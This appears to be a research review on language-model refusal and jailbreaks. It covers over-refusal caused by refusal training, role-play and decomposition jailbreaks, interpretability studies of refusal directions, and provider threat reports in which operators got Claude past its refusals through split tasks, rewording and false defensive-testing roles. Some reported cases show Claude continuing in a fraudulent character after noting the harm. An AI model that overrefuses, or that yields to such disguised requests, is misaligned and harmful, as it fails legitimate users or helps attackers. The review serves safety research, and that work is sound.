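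Xue and colleagues took a version of Llama 3 8B that had lost its tendency to refuse and trained it to refuse a set of harmful requests. They then tested it on harmless versions of those requests, which GPT-4o had produced by removing the harmful parts. The model had refused 3.6% of these harmless versions before the training and refused all of them afterwards. When the training also included harmless requests with helpful answers, it refused 71%, and this fell to 45% when GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions to be much less like the originals. The model was therefore reacting partly to how closely a request resembled its refusal examples, whether or not the request was harmful.

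Their remedy is to also train on the harmless remainders, paired with helpful answers. They needed only 248 of these, and compared them with about 22,000 ordinary examples unrelated to the harmful requests. The table gives the results for Llama 3 in percent.

| Measure | Before training | With ordinary examples | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless JailbreakBench requests refused | 10.0 | 96.0 | 56.0 |
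| Harmless but suspicious-sounding requests refused (OR-Bench) | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| School maths problems refused | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

The matched examples greatly reduced over-refusal, and the model answered only slightly more harmful requests. However, it still refused 56% of the harmless JailbreakBench requests, up from 10% before training, although Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below the level before training. The comparison also makes the method look better than it would against a realistic model, because a model that refuses 96% of school maths problems is far worse than anything a company would release. Xue and colleagues also identified refusals by keywords, which can miscount them.

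Despite these limits, the results help explain what happened when GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to refuse past-tense questions. More refusal examples made it safer against one kind of rewording, but it also began refusing harmless requests on similar topics. Adding matched harmless examples can limit this problem, but a developer then needs to prepare both kinds of example for every new form of request.

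### Judging the answer instead

Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggested that it might be easier to detect harmful answers than to anticipate every wording of a harmful request. OpenAI's safe-completion training applies a similar idea by rewarding answers for being both safe and helpful. Rewording a request should then help an attacker little, because dangerous details in the answer are just as dangerous however the request is worded.

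Yuan and colleagues describe three kinds of reply that the model learns to choose from: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out the dangerous details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. OpenAI also changed its policy on wrongdoing, which is now based on whether the reply would make a harmful act materially easier rather than whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for something illegal.

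To test safe-completion training, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They gave both versions about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, and another model sorted the prompts by apparent intent and graded the answers. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe as the other on harmless and malicious ones. It did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, although they think the extra failures were mostly minor.

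The safe-completion model's helpfulness score rose most on malicious prompts, by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4. The score covered only safe answers. A bare refusal got 1, so a model could score higher by explaining the risks or suggesting a legal alternative, as the safe-completion model had learned to do.

Yuan and colleagues also compared o3, which had ordinary refusal training, with GPT-5. GPT-5's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. Its unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers involved moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 was also newer and more capable, so the comparison between the two matched versions is better evidence about the training method.

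OpenAI ran these tests itself, and its automatic graders applied the same policies it had used in training. A further test reduces this concern, because its human reviewers compared answers to 2,000 prompts without knowing OpenAI's policy or which model had written each answer. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers as safe, against 87% for the matched version, and found its answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The main benefit in this test was therefore more helpful answers, with at most a small gain in safety.

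None of these tests directly measured the effect of rewording. The gain on dual-use prompts is encouraging because the wording of such prompts doesn't make the user's purpose clear. A direct test would give both matched versions the same request in several wordings and check whether the answers contained the same dangerous details. Golchin and Wetter's pairs of requests could be used for this, but they didn't test any GPT-5 model.

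OpenAI's policy also deliberately lets some replies depend on wording. If a user clearly states a harmful purpose, the model should withhold even general information that it would give to someone else. This is reasonable because a stated purpose is evidence about the user. Two wordings of a request can therefore get different replies, but neither reply should contain the dangerous details.

*ALTSTEER* keeps more of the traditional approach. It aims to make refusals more informative and constructive without changing which requests a model refuses. This could make refusals less frustrating, but rewording would presumably still work wherever it works now.

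Other researchers later included GPT-5 in their experiments, though not to test safe-completion training in particular. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 resisted jailbreaks better than the other six models but was much weaker against decomposition. Safe-completion training may have contributed to its resistance to jailbreaks, but so may its other safeguards. One would expect a model trained with a reward that scores each answer separately to be weak against decomposition.

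## Measurements inside the models

Behaviour alone can't show why a role makes a model answer a harmful request. The role might keep the model from recognising the harm, or the model might recognise it and answer anyway. Researchers can investigate this in open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can read and change the numbers it computes.

### Activations, directions and steering

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called an activation. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. A single number rarely means much, but patterns across the whole list often do.

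Researchers usually find such patterns by comparing averages. Suppose Ana's friends record the assistant's activations while it answers fifty questions as itself, and again while it answers them as the caterer. They average each set and subtract the caterer's average from the other, which gives a *direction*. They can then measure how far any new activation lies along it. If this reading averages 10 for the assistant as itself and 2 for the caterer, a later reading of 3 suggests that the assistant is still playing the caterer.

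A reading shows only a correlation. *Steering* changes activations while the model runs to test whether the direction influences its behavior. If the friends add 5 to the reading and the assistant stops talking like a caterer, the direction affects how it talks. But steering can put a model into a state that no prompt would produce, so a large effect doesn't prove that the direction has the same effect in ordinary use.

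### The assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped the characters that Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B can play. They gave each model 275 roles, from editor and lawyer to ghost and hive, and asked it 240 questions under five prompts for each role. They averaged the activations from the in-character answers and looked for the directions along which the roles differed most.

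The main direction was nearly the same in all three models. Characters such as bards and ghosts were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. The default assistant, the character a model plays when nobody assigns it one, was within 3% of the evaluators' end. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the *assistant axis* as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over the roles. A high reading means the model is close to its default character.

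A test of whether the axis matters for safety used 1,100 prompts that combined a role with a harmful question. The models gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of the questions without the role, and to between 65.3% and 88.5% with it. Steering towards the assistant end significantly reduced the harmful answers, but refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. Usually the model still answered, but harmlessly. Llama, for example, suggested boycotts where it had previously suggested vandalism. The axis therefore seems to affect which character the model plays more than whether it refuses.

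Distance from the default assistant only roughly predicts harmful answers. In another test, each model answered an unrelated question in one of the 275 roles and then a harmful question. The further the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, but the correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Playing an angel and playing a demon moved a model about equally far, but models gave more harmful answers as the demon. Harmful answers were very rare close to the assistant end.

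Models also moved along the axis when nobody had assigned a role. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models being tested stayed near their default character during coding and writing, but moved away from it when users confided their feelings or asked philosophical questions about AI. In one conversation, Llama ended up encouraging the suicidal thoughts of a distressed user who was not trying to get past any safeguard.

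The user's latest message largely predicted where the next answer would fall on the axis, so movement along it is often reversible. Qwen, told to play a dealer in inside information, consistently answered unethical questions at first. After several ordinary requests for explanations, it returned to its usual range and refused the next harmful question in half of the runs. This fits Luz de Araujo and colleagues' finding that models gradually drop their assigned characters in long conversations.

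### Capping the drift

Lu and colleagues' remedy, *activation capping*, sets a minimum reading τ on the axis:

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(reading − τ, 0)

Here *h* is the activation and *v* is the axis, scaled to length 1. If τ is 8, the formula raises a reading of 3 by 5, to 8, and leaves a reading of 9 unchanged. Unlike ordinary steering, capping does not change the activation as long as the reading stays in its usual range.

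They set the threshold τ close to the default assistant's average reading and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers to the role-based prompts fell by nearly 60%, and the models did no worse overall on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

This reduction is relative, so with starting rates between 65.3% and 88.5%, between 26% and 35% of the prompts would still work. Lu and colleagues chose the setting based on its results on these same tests, so it may do less well on others. The ability tests didn't measure refusals of harmless requests or how well a capped model plays characters that people legitimately want. Capped Qwen still accepted the role of the dealer, but it refused the unethical questions or suggested legal alternatives.

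### Taking a role-play prompt apart

Lu and colleagues tested each role prompt as a whole. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) wrote four prompts with professional settings and divided each into three parts: a role, a scenario, and instructions about the task and the form of the answer. They put 457 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench into all eight combinations of these parts. The table gives average results, in percent, for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. "Other" includes safe discussion and fragments too thin to be useful.

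| Parts present | Harmful answer | Refused | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 78.0 | 8.1 |
| Role | 17.7 | 73.3 | 9.0 |
| Scenario | 19.3 | 64.0 | 16.7 |
| Instructions | 26.4 | 64.6 | 9.0 |
| Role and scenario | 50.5 | 23.6 | 25.8 |
| Role and instructions | 50.9 | 40.3 | 8.8 |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8 | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| All three | 80.2 | 4.4 | 15.4 |

The three parts raised the rate of harmful answers by about 4, 5 and 13 points separately, and by 66 points together. The scenario and the instructions accounted for most of the combined increase. They brought the rate to 65.8% without any role, and the role added another 14 points. Much of the effect that people attribute to a role may therefore come from the text that accompanies it. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that role prompts alone added little.

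The table also shows why refusals are a poor measure of harm. The refusal rate was about 24% whether a scenario was added to the role or to the instructions, but the share of harmful answers was 15 percentage points higher when it was added to the instructions.

Qwen3 14B, which isn't in the table, did worse than the other models. With all three parts present, it gave harmful answers to 97.3% of the AdvBench requests and 86.0% of the HarmBench ones.

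Each effect is that of a particular piece of text, not of roles or scenarios in general, and some of the fictional framing remained in the instructions. The labels are also uncertain. Language models judged the answers and marked about 16% of their labels as doubtful, and people did not check a representative sample. Chowdhury and colleagues considered a very pessimistic case, in which all the doubtful and "other" labels were wrong in the least favourable way. In that case, the scenario and the instructions would each still add harm when the other was present, but the role's own contribution and the finding that the parts strengthen each other might disappear.

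Chowdhury and colleagues wrote a harmless counterpart to each harmful request, with the same topic and format. When they put these counterparts into one prompt's scenario and instructions, the judge still classed 31% of Llama's answers as harmful. Either the prompt leads Llama to produce harmful content whatever the request, or the judge is too strict, and the researchers couldn't tell which.

### Where the difference fades

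The harmless counterparts also made it possible to look for the difference between harmful and harmless requests inside the models. Chowdhury and colleagues measured the average difference in activations at two points in the prompt. One was the request itself, and the other was the marker that opens the model's reply, which is the last thing the model reads before it writes. They then calculated how much of the difference survived inside a role-play prompt:

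score = (*d* · *r*) / (*r* · *r*)

In this formula, *r* is the difference for plain requests, *d* is the difference inside the role-play prompt, and the dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results. If the harmful and harmless requests are 10 apart when asked plainly and 7.5 apart in the same direction inside the prompt, the score is 0.75. A score of 0 means nothing remains along the original direction.

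The table gives AdvBench scores averaged over the last quarter of each model's layers. The first two columns of scores cover requests that the model refused when asked plainly but not when asked inside the role-play prompt. The last column covers requests that it refused both times.

| Model | At the request, refusal lost | At the reply, refusal lost | At the reply, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|
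| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 | 0.07 | none refused |

The difference stayed strong at the request but mostly faded by the start of the reply. It faded less when the model still refused. Chowdhury and colleagues found the same pattern on HarmBench, and the gap between cases where the model stopped refusing and cases where it still refused remained when they left out prompts with few refusals.

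The contrast between the request and the start of the reply arises partly because these models process text from left to right. Instructions that come after a request can therefore change the activations at the start of the reply but not at the request. A small average difference at the start of the reply means that less of the information about the harm lies along the original direction, not that all of it is gone.

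Changing the activations gives stronger evidence. When Chowdhury and colleagues added the missing difference back at the start of the reply, the models refused again. The best setting restored all of Llama's refusals, 92–100% of Gemma's and 71–100% of Qwen2.5's, depending on the prompt. In Qwen3, the edit raised refusals by about 100 percentage points with two of the prompts but by only 0.2 with another. However, they calculated and tested these edits on the same requests.

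A stricter test used a separate set of requests, although most of them had already appeared earlier in the project. In prompts without a role, reversing the scenario's average effect on the activations reduced harmful answers by 13 to 72 points, depending on the model. It also raised refusals of harmless requests, by 34 points in Llama and 87 in Gemma. The edit therefore made these models more likely to refuse in general, and did much less to restore their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

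A narrower edit in Llama looked more selective. Chowdhury and colleagues edited the output of three attention heads, small components that bring in information from elsewhere in the text. They replaced it with what those heads produced when the scenario was absent. Harmful answers fell by 56 points, and refusals of harmless requests hardly changed. But only 14% of the answers to those harmless requests had been useful before the edit, so the test couldn't show whether the edit would preserve good answers.

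### A compliant persona and the refusal direction

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, steered two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, directly towards a persona. Earlier research had found a direction that strongly influences whether a chat model refuses. Zhong and Li found another for a compliant character and compared the two. On a scale where −1 means opposite and 0 means unrelated, the two directions scored −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Steering towards compliance is therefore not simply steering away from refusal. The compliant direction was also nearly unrelated to the assistant axis, which tracks how closely a model resembles its default character, so a model's readiness to comply is largely separate from that resemblance.

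They tested the models on 313 harmful requests and counted garbled answers separately. The table gives percentages.

| Model and condition | Refused | Answered | Garbled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, unchanged | 97.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Llama, compliant persona added | 1.6 | 42.2 | 56.2 |
| Llama, persona added and removed at the same layer | 96.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Llama, persona added and removed two layers later | 85.9 | 10.2 | 3.8 |
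| Qwen, unchanged | 69.0 | 5.1 | 25.9 |
| Qwen, compliant persona added | 31.9 | 30.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen, persona added and removed at the same layer | 67.1 | 6.4 | 26.5 |
| Qwen, persona added and removed two layers later | 75.7 | 12.8 | 11.5 |

The return to 96.8% is weaker evidence than it seems, because Zhong and Li removed the persona at the layer where they had just added it, which is almost the same as never adding it. When they removed a random direction instead, as a control, Llama's refusal rate stayed at 1.6%, but that is expected because removing a random direction wouldn't undo the addition. Their test two layers later is more informative because the persona had by then passed through part of the model. Removing it there still restored most of Llama's refusals and all of Qwen's.

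Zhong and Li conclude that the persona acts after the model has formed a refusal, and stops that refusal from reaching the answer. As support, they strengthened the refusal direction while the persona was in place. This raised Llama's refusal rate from 1.6% to 42.8% when done in one late layer and to 65.5% when done in two, but did almost nothing to restore refusals when done in an earlier layer. These results fit their account, but the earlier edit seems to have caused a different failure. Llama stopped refusing, yet a judge of harmful content counted under 1% of its answers as successes. Zhong and Li acknowledge this problem and base their main claim on the removal tests.

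More than half of the steered Llama's answers were garbled, which suggests that steering affected the model much more strongly than a role in a prompt would. The experiment shows that something other than the refusal direction can turn off refusals, but not that assigning a role in a prompt has the same effect.

### Strengthening refusal under a role

If a role only weakened refusal, strengthening refusal should solve the problem. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tried this mainly in Falcon-Mamba 7B. Falcon-Mamba is a state-space model, which updates a running summary of the text, whereas most language models are transformers, which use attention to look back at earlier words.

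They trained a detector to recognise harmful requests from the model's activations. Whenever it detected one, they strengthened the refusal direction for the whole reply. The attack success rate fell from 98.0% to 5.0% for prompts that make the model begin its reply agreeably, from 87.0% to 16.5% for prompts with a fictional setting, and from 81.5% to 30.0% for prompts that assign a persona.

The detector can't have caused the weaker result for personas, because strengthening refusal on every prompt, without any detector, also left the rate at 30.0%. In Mistral 7B, a transformer, strengthening refusal didn't help against personas at all. When Bosco and Srinivasan also suppressed the persona in Falcon-Mamba, the rate fell further, to 17.5%, which agrees with Zhong and Li's evidence that persona and refusal are partly separate. But combining the two changes failed in RWKV-6 and Zamba2, the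 other two non-transformer models Bosco and Srinivasan tried.

### Registering harm without acting on it

Together, these experiments make it likely that a model assigned a role can register harm without acting on it. "Register" means only that harmful and harmless requests produce different activations, not that the model understands the harm. If models do this, teaching them to recognise more kinds of harmful request won't be enough, because the weak point is how that recognition affects the reply.

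The difference in activations might reflect wording instead of harm, because a role-play prompt leaves AdvBench's many triggering cues in place. Bosco and Srinivasan checked for this using harmful and harmless prompts matched for length and sentence structure. They measured the probability that a detector would score a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing. A detector using only surface features scored 0.54, and one using Falcon-Mamba's activations scored 0.99. When they left the hardest category of harm out of the training, the score on that category was 0.78. The activations therefore reflect more than wording, but a detector trained on some kinds of harm recognises others less reliably.

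A role can also hide the harm from a detector. In RWKV-6, the share of harmful requests that the detector flagged fell from 100% to 0% with a well-known persona prompt. Information about the harm may still have been present in the model in a form that this simple detector couldn't read, but a developer relying on the detector would have had no warning.

Where a detector does work, the model itself doesn't have to refuse. Bosco and Srinivasan found that returning a fixed refusal whenever the detector fired worked as well as strengthening refusal inside the model, though both methods also refused nearly half of a difficult set of harmless requests. Such a detector doesn't help against decomposition, because the separate requests contain no harm for it to detect.

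### From small open models to frontier ones

Most of these models have between 7 and 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest have 70 billion, and none is a frontier model. The refusal direction seems to be shared by models of different designs. After a single rotation of its coordinates, Llama's direction controlled refusals in Falcon-Mamba about as well as Falcon-Mamba's own direction did. But those two models are similar in size, so this is weak evidence about much larger models with far more safety training.

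Chowdhury and colleagues repeated one role-play prompt on Llama 3.1 70B. The model gave harmful answers to 34% of the AdvBench requests, while the 8B version did so for 82% of a subset of them. The larger model was clearly safer, but its activations showed the same pattern when it answered harmfully, with the score falling from 0.74 at the request to 0.07 at the start of the reply. Scale may therefore make the failure rarer without changing how it happens, although one prompt and one model are weak evidence. Size isn't the only factor, since Qwen3 14B did worse than the smaller models.

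Reasoning before answering made little difference to how often Qwen3 gave harmful answers. Inside role-play prompts, it gave harmful answers to 91% of the AdvBench requests with reasoning turned on and 97% with reasoning off, and the rates on HarmBench were almost equal. The closest parallel in a closed model comes from Andriushchenko and Flammarion's study, where the o1 models tended to note possible harm and then answer. But that study concerns rewording, and a summary of a model's reasoning doesn't measure its activations.

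Closed models also have safeguards that these experiments left out. A role-play prompt usually leaves the harmful request visible, so a guard model can still catch it when the chat model fails to refuse.

Developers of closed models have the access needed to check whether the same pattern occurs in their models. Gallagher and two of his co-authors on the assistant axis paper work at Anthropic, which could take the same measurements in Claude, and the paper recommends repeating the work on frontier and reasoning models. If the difference between harmful and harmless requests stayed strong up to the start of the reply, heavier safety training would probably have strengthened the connection itself. If it faded as it does in small models, the lower failure rates of frontier models would need another explanation, such as their guard models.

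## Reports of real misuse, and a trial with people

Researchers who study decomposition cite a few incidents as evidence that people already use it. Brown and colleagues begin with an explosion in Las Vegas and later discuss fraudulent job applications. Kothamasu and colleagues cite an espionage campaign and reports by OpenAI and Reuters. The people in these incidents had real goals, unlike the simulated attackers in the experiments. However, the published accounts give far less detail than the experiments do about what people asked and what the models answered.

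### The incidents that researchers cite

In January 2025 a man set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel, killing one person and injuring seven. He had earlier asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition, and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, according to an Associated Press report that Brown and colleagues quote.

Brown and colleagues present this as decomposition, but the quoted questions don't show that he split a request to avoid a refusal, and they don't mention any refusals. People often ask one small question at a time when they plan something, and someone organising a legal fireworks display might ask some of the same ones. The questions include no role or cover story, so the simplest description is that he asked directly. Brown and colleagues also quote a Reuters report of a claim that this was the first incident on US soil in which ChatGPT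 helped someone build such a device. The list of topics isn't enough to establish that claim. To check it, an outsider would need the whole conversation, including ChatGPT's answers.

The job applications come from a 2025 OpenAI threat report. As Brown and colleagues summarise it, people applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models at each stage of recruitment, for example to draft cover letters and answer interview questions. An honest applicant would also make these requests one at a time, because applying for a job involves separate tasks, so the requests would be separate whether or not anyone wanted to hide the fraud. A cover letter for an invented person looks like any other unless the user reveals that the person is invented. The summary mentions no refusals here either, and only OpenAI can see the conversations.

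The espionage campaign is a much clearer case of deliberate splitting. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic detected the group in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

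The group combined splitting with a false role. Its software divided each attack into small technical tasks for separate copies of Claude, and Anthropic writes that each task looked legitimate in isolation. The operators also claimed to work for cybersecurity companies and told Claude it was helping with defensive testing. Security companies attack their clients' networks with permission, so this claim gave Claude an innocent explanation for the tasks.

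The assigned role probably hid harm that splitting the task could not hide. Claude also coordinated the work of its copies, which would have been hard without seeing how some of the steps fitted together. Some steps were also harmful in themselves, such as sorting stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. These steps were disguised prohibited actions, like the falsified records in DecompBench, so the campaign was at least partly a jailbreak.

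Anthropic writes that the operators had to convince Claude to take part, which suggests some reluctance, but it describes no specific refusal and gives no refusal rate. It also names no victims and publishes no technical traces, such as server addresses, that other security teams could look for. Outsiders therefore have to take its word that the attack happened, and for who was behind it and how much Claude did.

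### Refused openly, then granted in part

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In several of them, Claude refused some requests and later helped with related work. The table lists five.

| Operation | Refused or blocked | What the operators obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Malware and phishing pages aimed at Iranians | Nine out of ten openly malicious requests | Parts of the same work, in smaller sessions |
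| Surveillance of Iranians by state-linked units | Explicit requests for profiling and propaganda | Much of the surveillance software |
| Guided weapons in Yemen | Many requests | Guidance software, in sessions that hid its purpose |
| Surveillance of dissent in China | A weekly report | Guidance naming ten private citizens as targets, after further prompting |
| Election manipulation in Malaysia | Several requests, including one that Claude identified as defamation | Work towards the same capability, in milder wording |

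The first case comes closest to the experiments that compared direct requests with split ones. However, Anthropic gives a refusal rate only for the openly malicious requests, and says its safeguards were less consistent for the fragmented ones. This fits Kothamasu and colleagues' finding that agents refuse far less often when a task arrives in steps, but it doesn't show that the drop was as large in real use. The fragmented requests may also have been milder.

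Some of the pieces were also harmful on their own. The operator presented the projects as ordinary web development, which fairly describes some of the pages but not a program, also built with Claude, that secretly records what someone types. The safeguards therefore missed some openly harmful components as well as the purpose of the harmless ones.

In the Iranian surveillance case, Claude refused explicit requests to profile people but helped write software for profiling them. This resembles Jones and colleagues' division of a task into a hard but benign part and an easy but malicious one, since the operators could use the finished software without Claude. But one of the tools was a browser extension that posed as a guide to prayer times while collecting people's identities, and a developer who knew this would be unlikely to consider building it benign.

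Rewording also appears in these cases. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to score a radio station's staff partly on their political loyalty. When Claude flagged the political criteria, the operator gave them neutral names and kept the scoring. This is close to pure rewording, because the scores still measured the same thing. Claude also refused to name real people as militants, and the operator used claims from anonymous sources instead. This changed the content as well as the wording, so the refusal did have some effect.

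A Russian procurement case is the closest reported example of a task split entirely into acceptable requests. Claude helped a user find suppliers, draft requests for price quotes and prepare tender documents for goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic writes that such requests are hard to detect because each seems mundane. But the user stated the purpose in other requests, and Claude still wrote briefings that explicitly described the purchases as a way to evade European trade controls.

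### What the roles were for

Operators assigned Claude roles in many of these cases, but often for reasons that had little to do with refusals. Such roles can improve the work without disguising it. The weapons developers in Yemen divided the work among copies of Claude, making one the programmer, another the researcher and a third the reviewer. An operator in China who was designing a defence against torpedoes had Claude play a hostile expert and criticise each draft of a proposal.

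Other roles stated the purpose openly. One operator told Claude to act as a public opinion analyst serving the Chinese government, then asked for reports on dissidents. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude would have refused without the role, so the role may have affected only the style of the reports. A role's appearance in a threat report therefore doesn't show that it worked as a jailbreak.

Assigning a model a role can hide harm from it, as happened on a network of dating apps. A company in China used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people, who chatted with at least 25,000 users during two weeks in April 2026. Users paid to keep chatting and believed that everyone they talked to was real. The company's system prompt looked like one for an ordinary companion app, and Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. A friendly message from an invented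 character is harmless if the reader knows the character is invented, so the fraud depended on what the company had told its users, which Claude mostly couldn't see.

In a few of the sampled exchanges, however, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning. Some of these users had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, and Claude still answered in character. Claude's behaviour resembles that of the small models in Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment, whose activations differed between harmful and harmless requests even when the models answered both. The similarity is only in behaviour, because Anthropic did not report measurements of Claude's activations.

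### Requests that needed no disguise

Some operators apparently asked directly for what they wanted. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards on behalf of the state intelligence service, including a component that removed the warrant requirement. In Bangladesh, an operator's program requested fabricated political news stories in fixed batches. Anthropic mentions no refusal or cover story in either case. Both are real-world counterparts to the harmful tasks that agents accepted without any splitting on the OpenAgentSafety and MT-AgentRisk benchmarks.

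Dual-use biology is different because a refusal may also obstruct legitimate research. Anthropic describes five projects by working scientists and stresses that it isn't accusing them of intending harm. Its classifiers blocked requests for help with a grant application on making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. They also limited a bird flu researcher to older, weaker models, which Anthropic judged to have given mostly clerical help. But Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete application for poxvirus research in about an hour, and the classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. Two toxin projects also went ahead largely unhindered because they concerned new compounds, and the classifiers are meant to keep novices away from known biological weapons.

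Nearly all of these researchers took steps to hide who or where they were, because Anthropic doesn't offer its models in their countries. They were evading controls on access, which is separate from getting a model to answer a prohibited question. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably infer what an expert intends to do with dual-use information, and that providers should offer such abilities only to verified users. Glukhov and colleagues' theory supports this, because a safeguard that can't distinguish two users has to treat them alike.

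The mosquito-borne virus case also shows that one provider's refusal may achieve little. The researchers used a platform that resold access to several models, and its developer added a feature that sent requests to a more permissive competitor when Claude would refuse them. The developer had described the feature as a fix for over-refusal, and Claude wrote much of the code for it.

### What threat reports leave out

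A provider can report only the misuse it detects. Anthropic, for example, analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026, which leaves out anyone who split a task well enough to avoid suspicion. People who gave up after one refusal are also unlikely to become case studies, and Anthropic chose the cases in its September 2026 report because they were unusually notable or novel. The reports therefore show that splitting, rewording and false roles sometimes work, but not how often people try them or how often they fail.

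Anthropic also decides what to disclose, and it has an interest in showing both that its safeguards work and that the dangers justify its restrictions on access. It does report failures, including cases where Claude complied over many sessions, which makes its accounts somewhat more credible.

Outsiders can check more details of the 2026 cases than of the 2025 espionage campaign. Anthropic now publishes web domains, account names and other traces for many of the operations. In July 2026 Microsoft described the same hotel Wi-Fi attack method that Anthropic attributes to a Russian group. Researchers at All Eyes on Wagner supplied the tip that led Anthropic to the operation in the Central African Republic and independently confirmed who was involved. This evidence can show that an operation took place, but only Anthropic can see what the operators asked Claude and what it refused. Press coverage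 doesn't provide an independent account of those exchanges. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, for example, attributes its account of the cases to Anthropic.

The reports also have no comparison group to show what the same people could have done without the model, though Anthropic tries to judge how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work in the espionage campaign doesn't measure misuse uplift, because if the group could have used another model equally well, Claude added little. The weapons developers in Yemen had already built simulation tools that didn't depend on Claude, and the surveillance system in Mali ran on local models, so banning the consultant's account didn't stop it.

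### A laboratory trial with novices

A randomised trial can supply the missing comparison between people with and without access to language models. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models.

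Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. These skills have both medical and dangerous uses. The participants received safety training and a description of each goal, but no protocols and no help with the equipment. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

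The main measure was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five people without them (6.6%). With the internet as the baseline, the measured uplift was −1.4 percentage points.

Too few people in either group succeeded for this result to show that models are useless or that they get in the way. The ratio between the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed with the internet alone and 40.4% with models. Using the success rate they observed in the internet group, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

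The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, though this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner on this task. Across the last four tasks, a larger share of that group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

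To make better use of the limited data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, or from about a quarter fewer successes to more than two and a half times as many. For completing the whole core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Even at the top of that range, a success rate of 6.6% would rise only to about 15%.

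The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the trial. It had a representative on the advisory board, and the researchers consulted it about the design, but it had no authority over the trial. The researchers registered the main measure before the trial began, which limits how much anyone could have shaped the result afterwards.

### Between an answer and a finished task

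Guard models can't explain the low completion rate, because Hong and colleagues used models with their safety classifiers turned off. The models may still have declined some requests, since turning off classifiers doesn't remove a model's own refusal training. The trial is therefore mainly evidence about what novices can do with a model's help when these classifiers are off. It doesn't test how well safeguards work or compare direct requests with split ones.

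The models' answers were often wrong, which was one obstacle. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but the models frequently produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Participants who had models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those who didn't, but were no more likely to request the right ones. A novice may not know enough to spot such mistakes, which is also a problem for anyone who splits a task and combines the answers.

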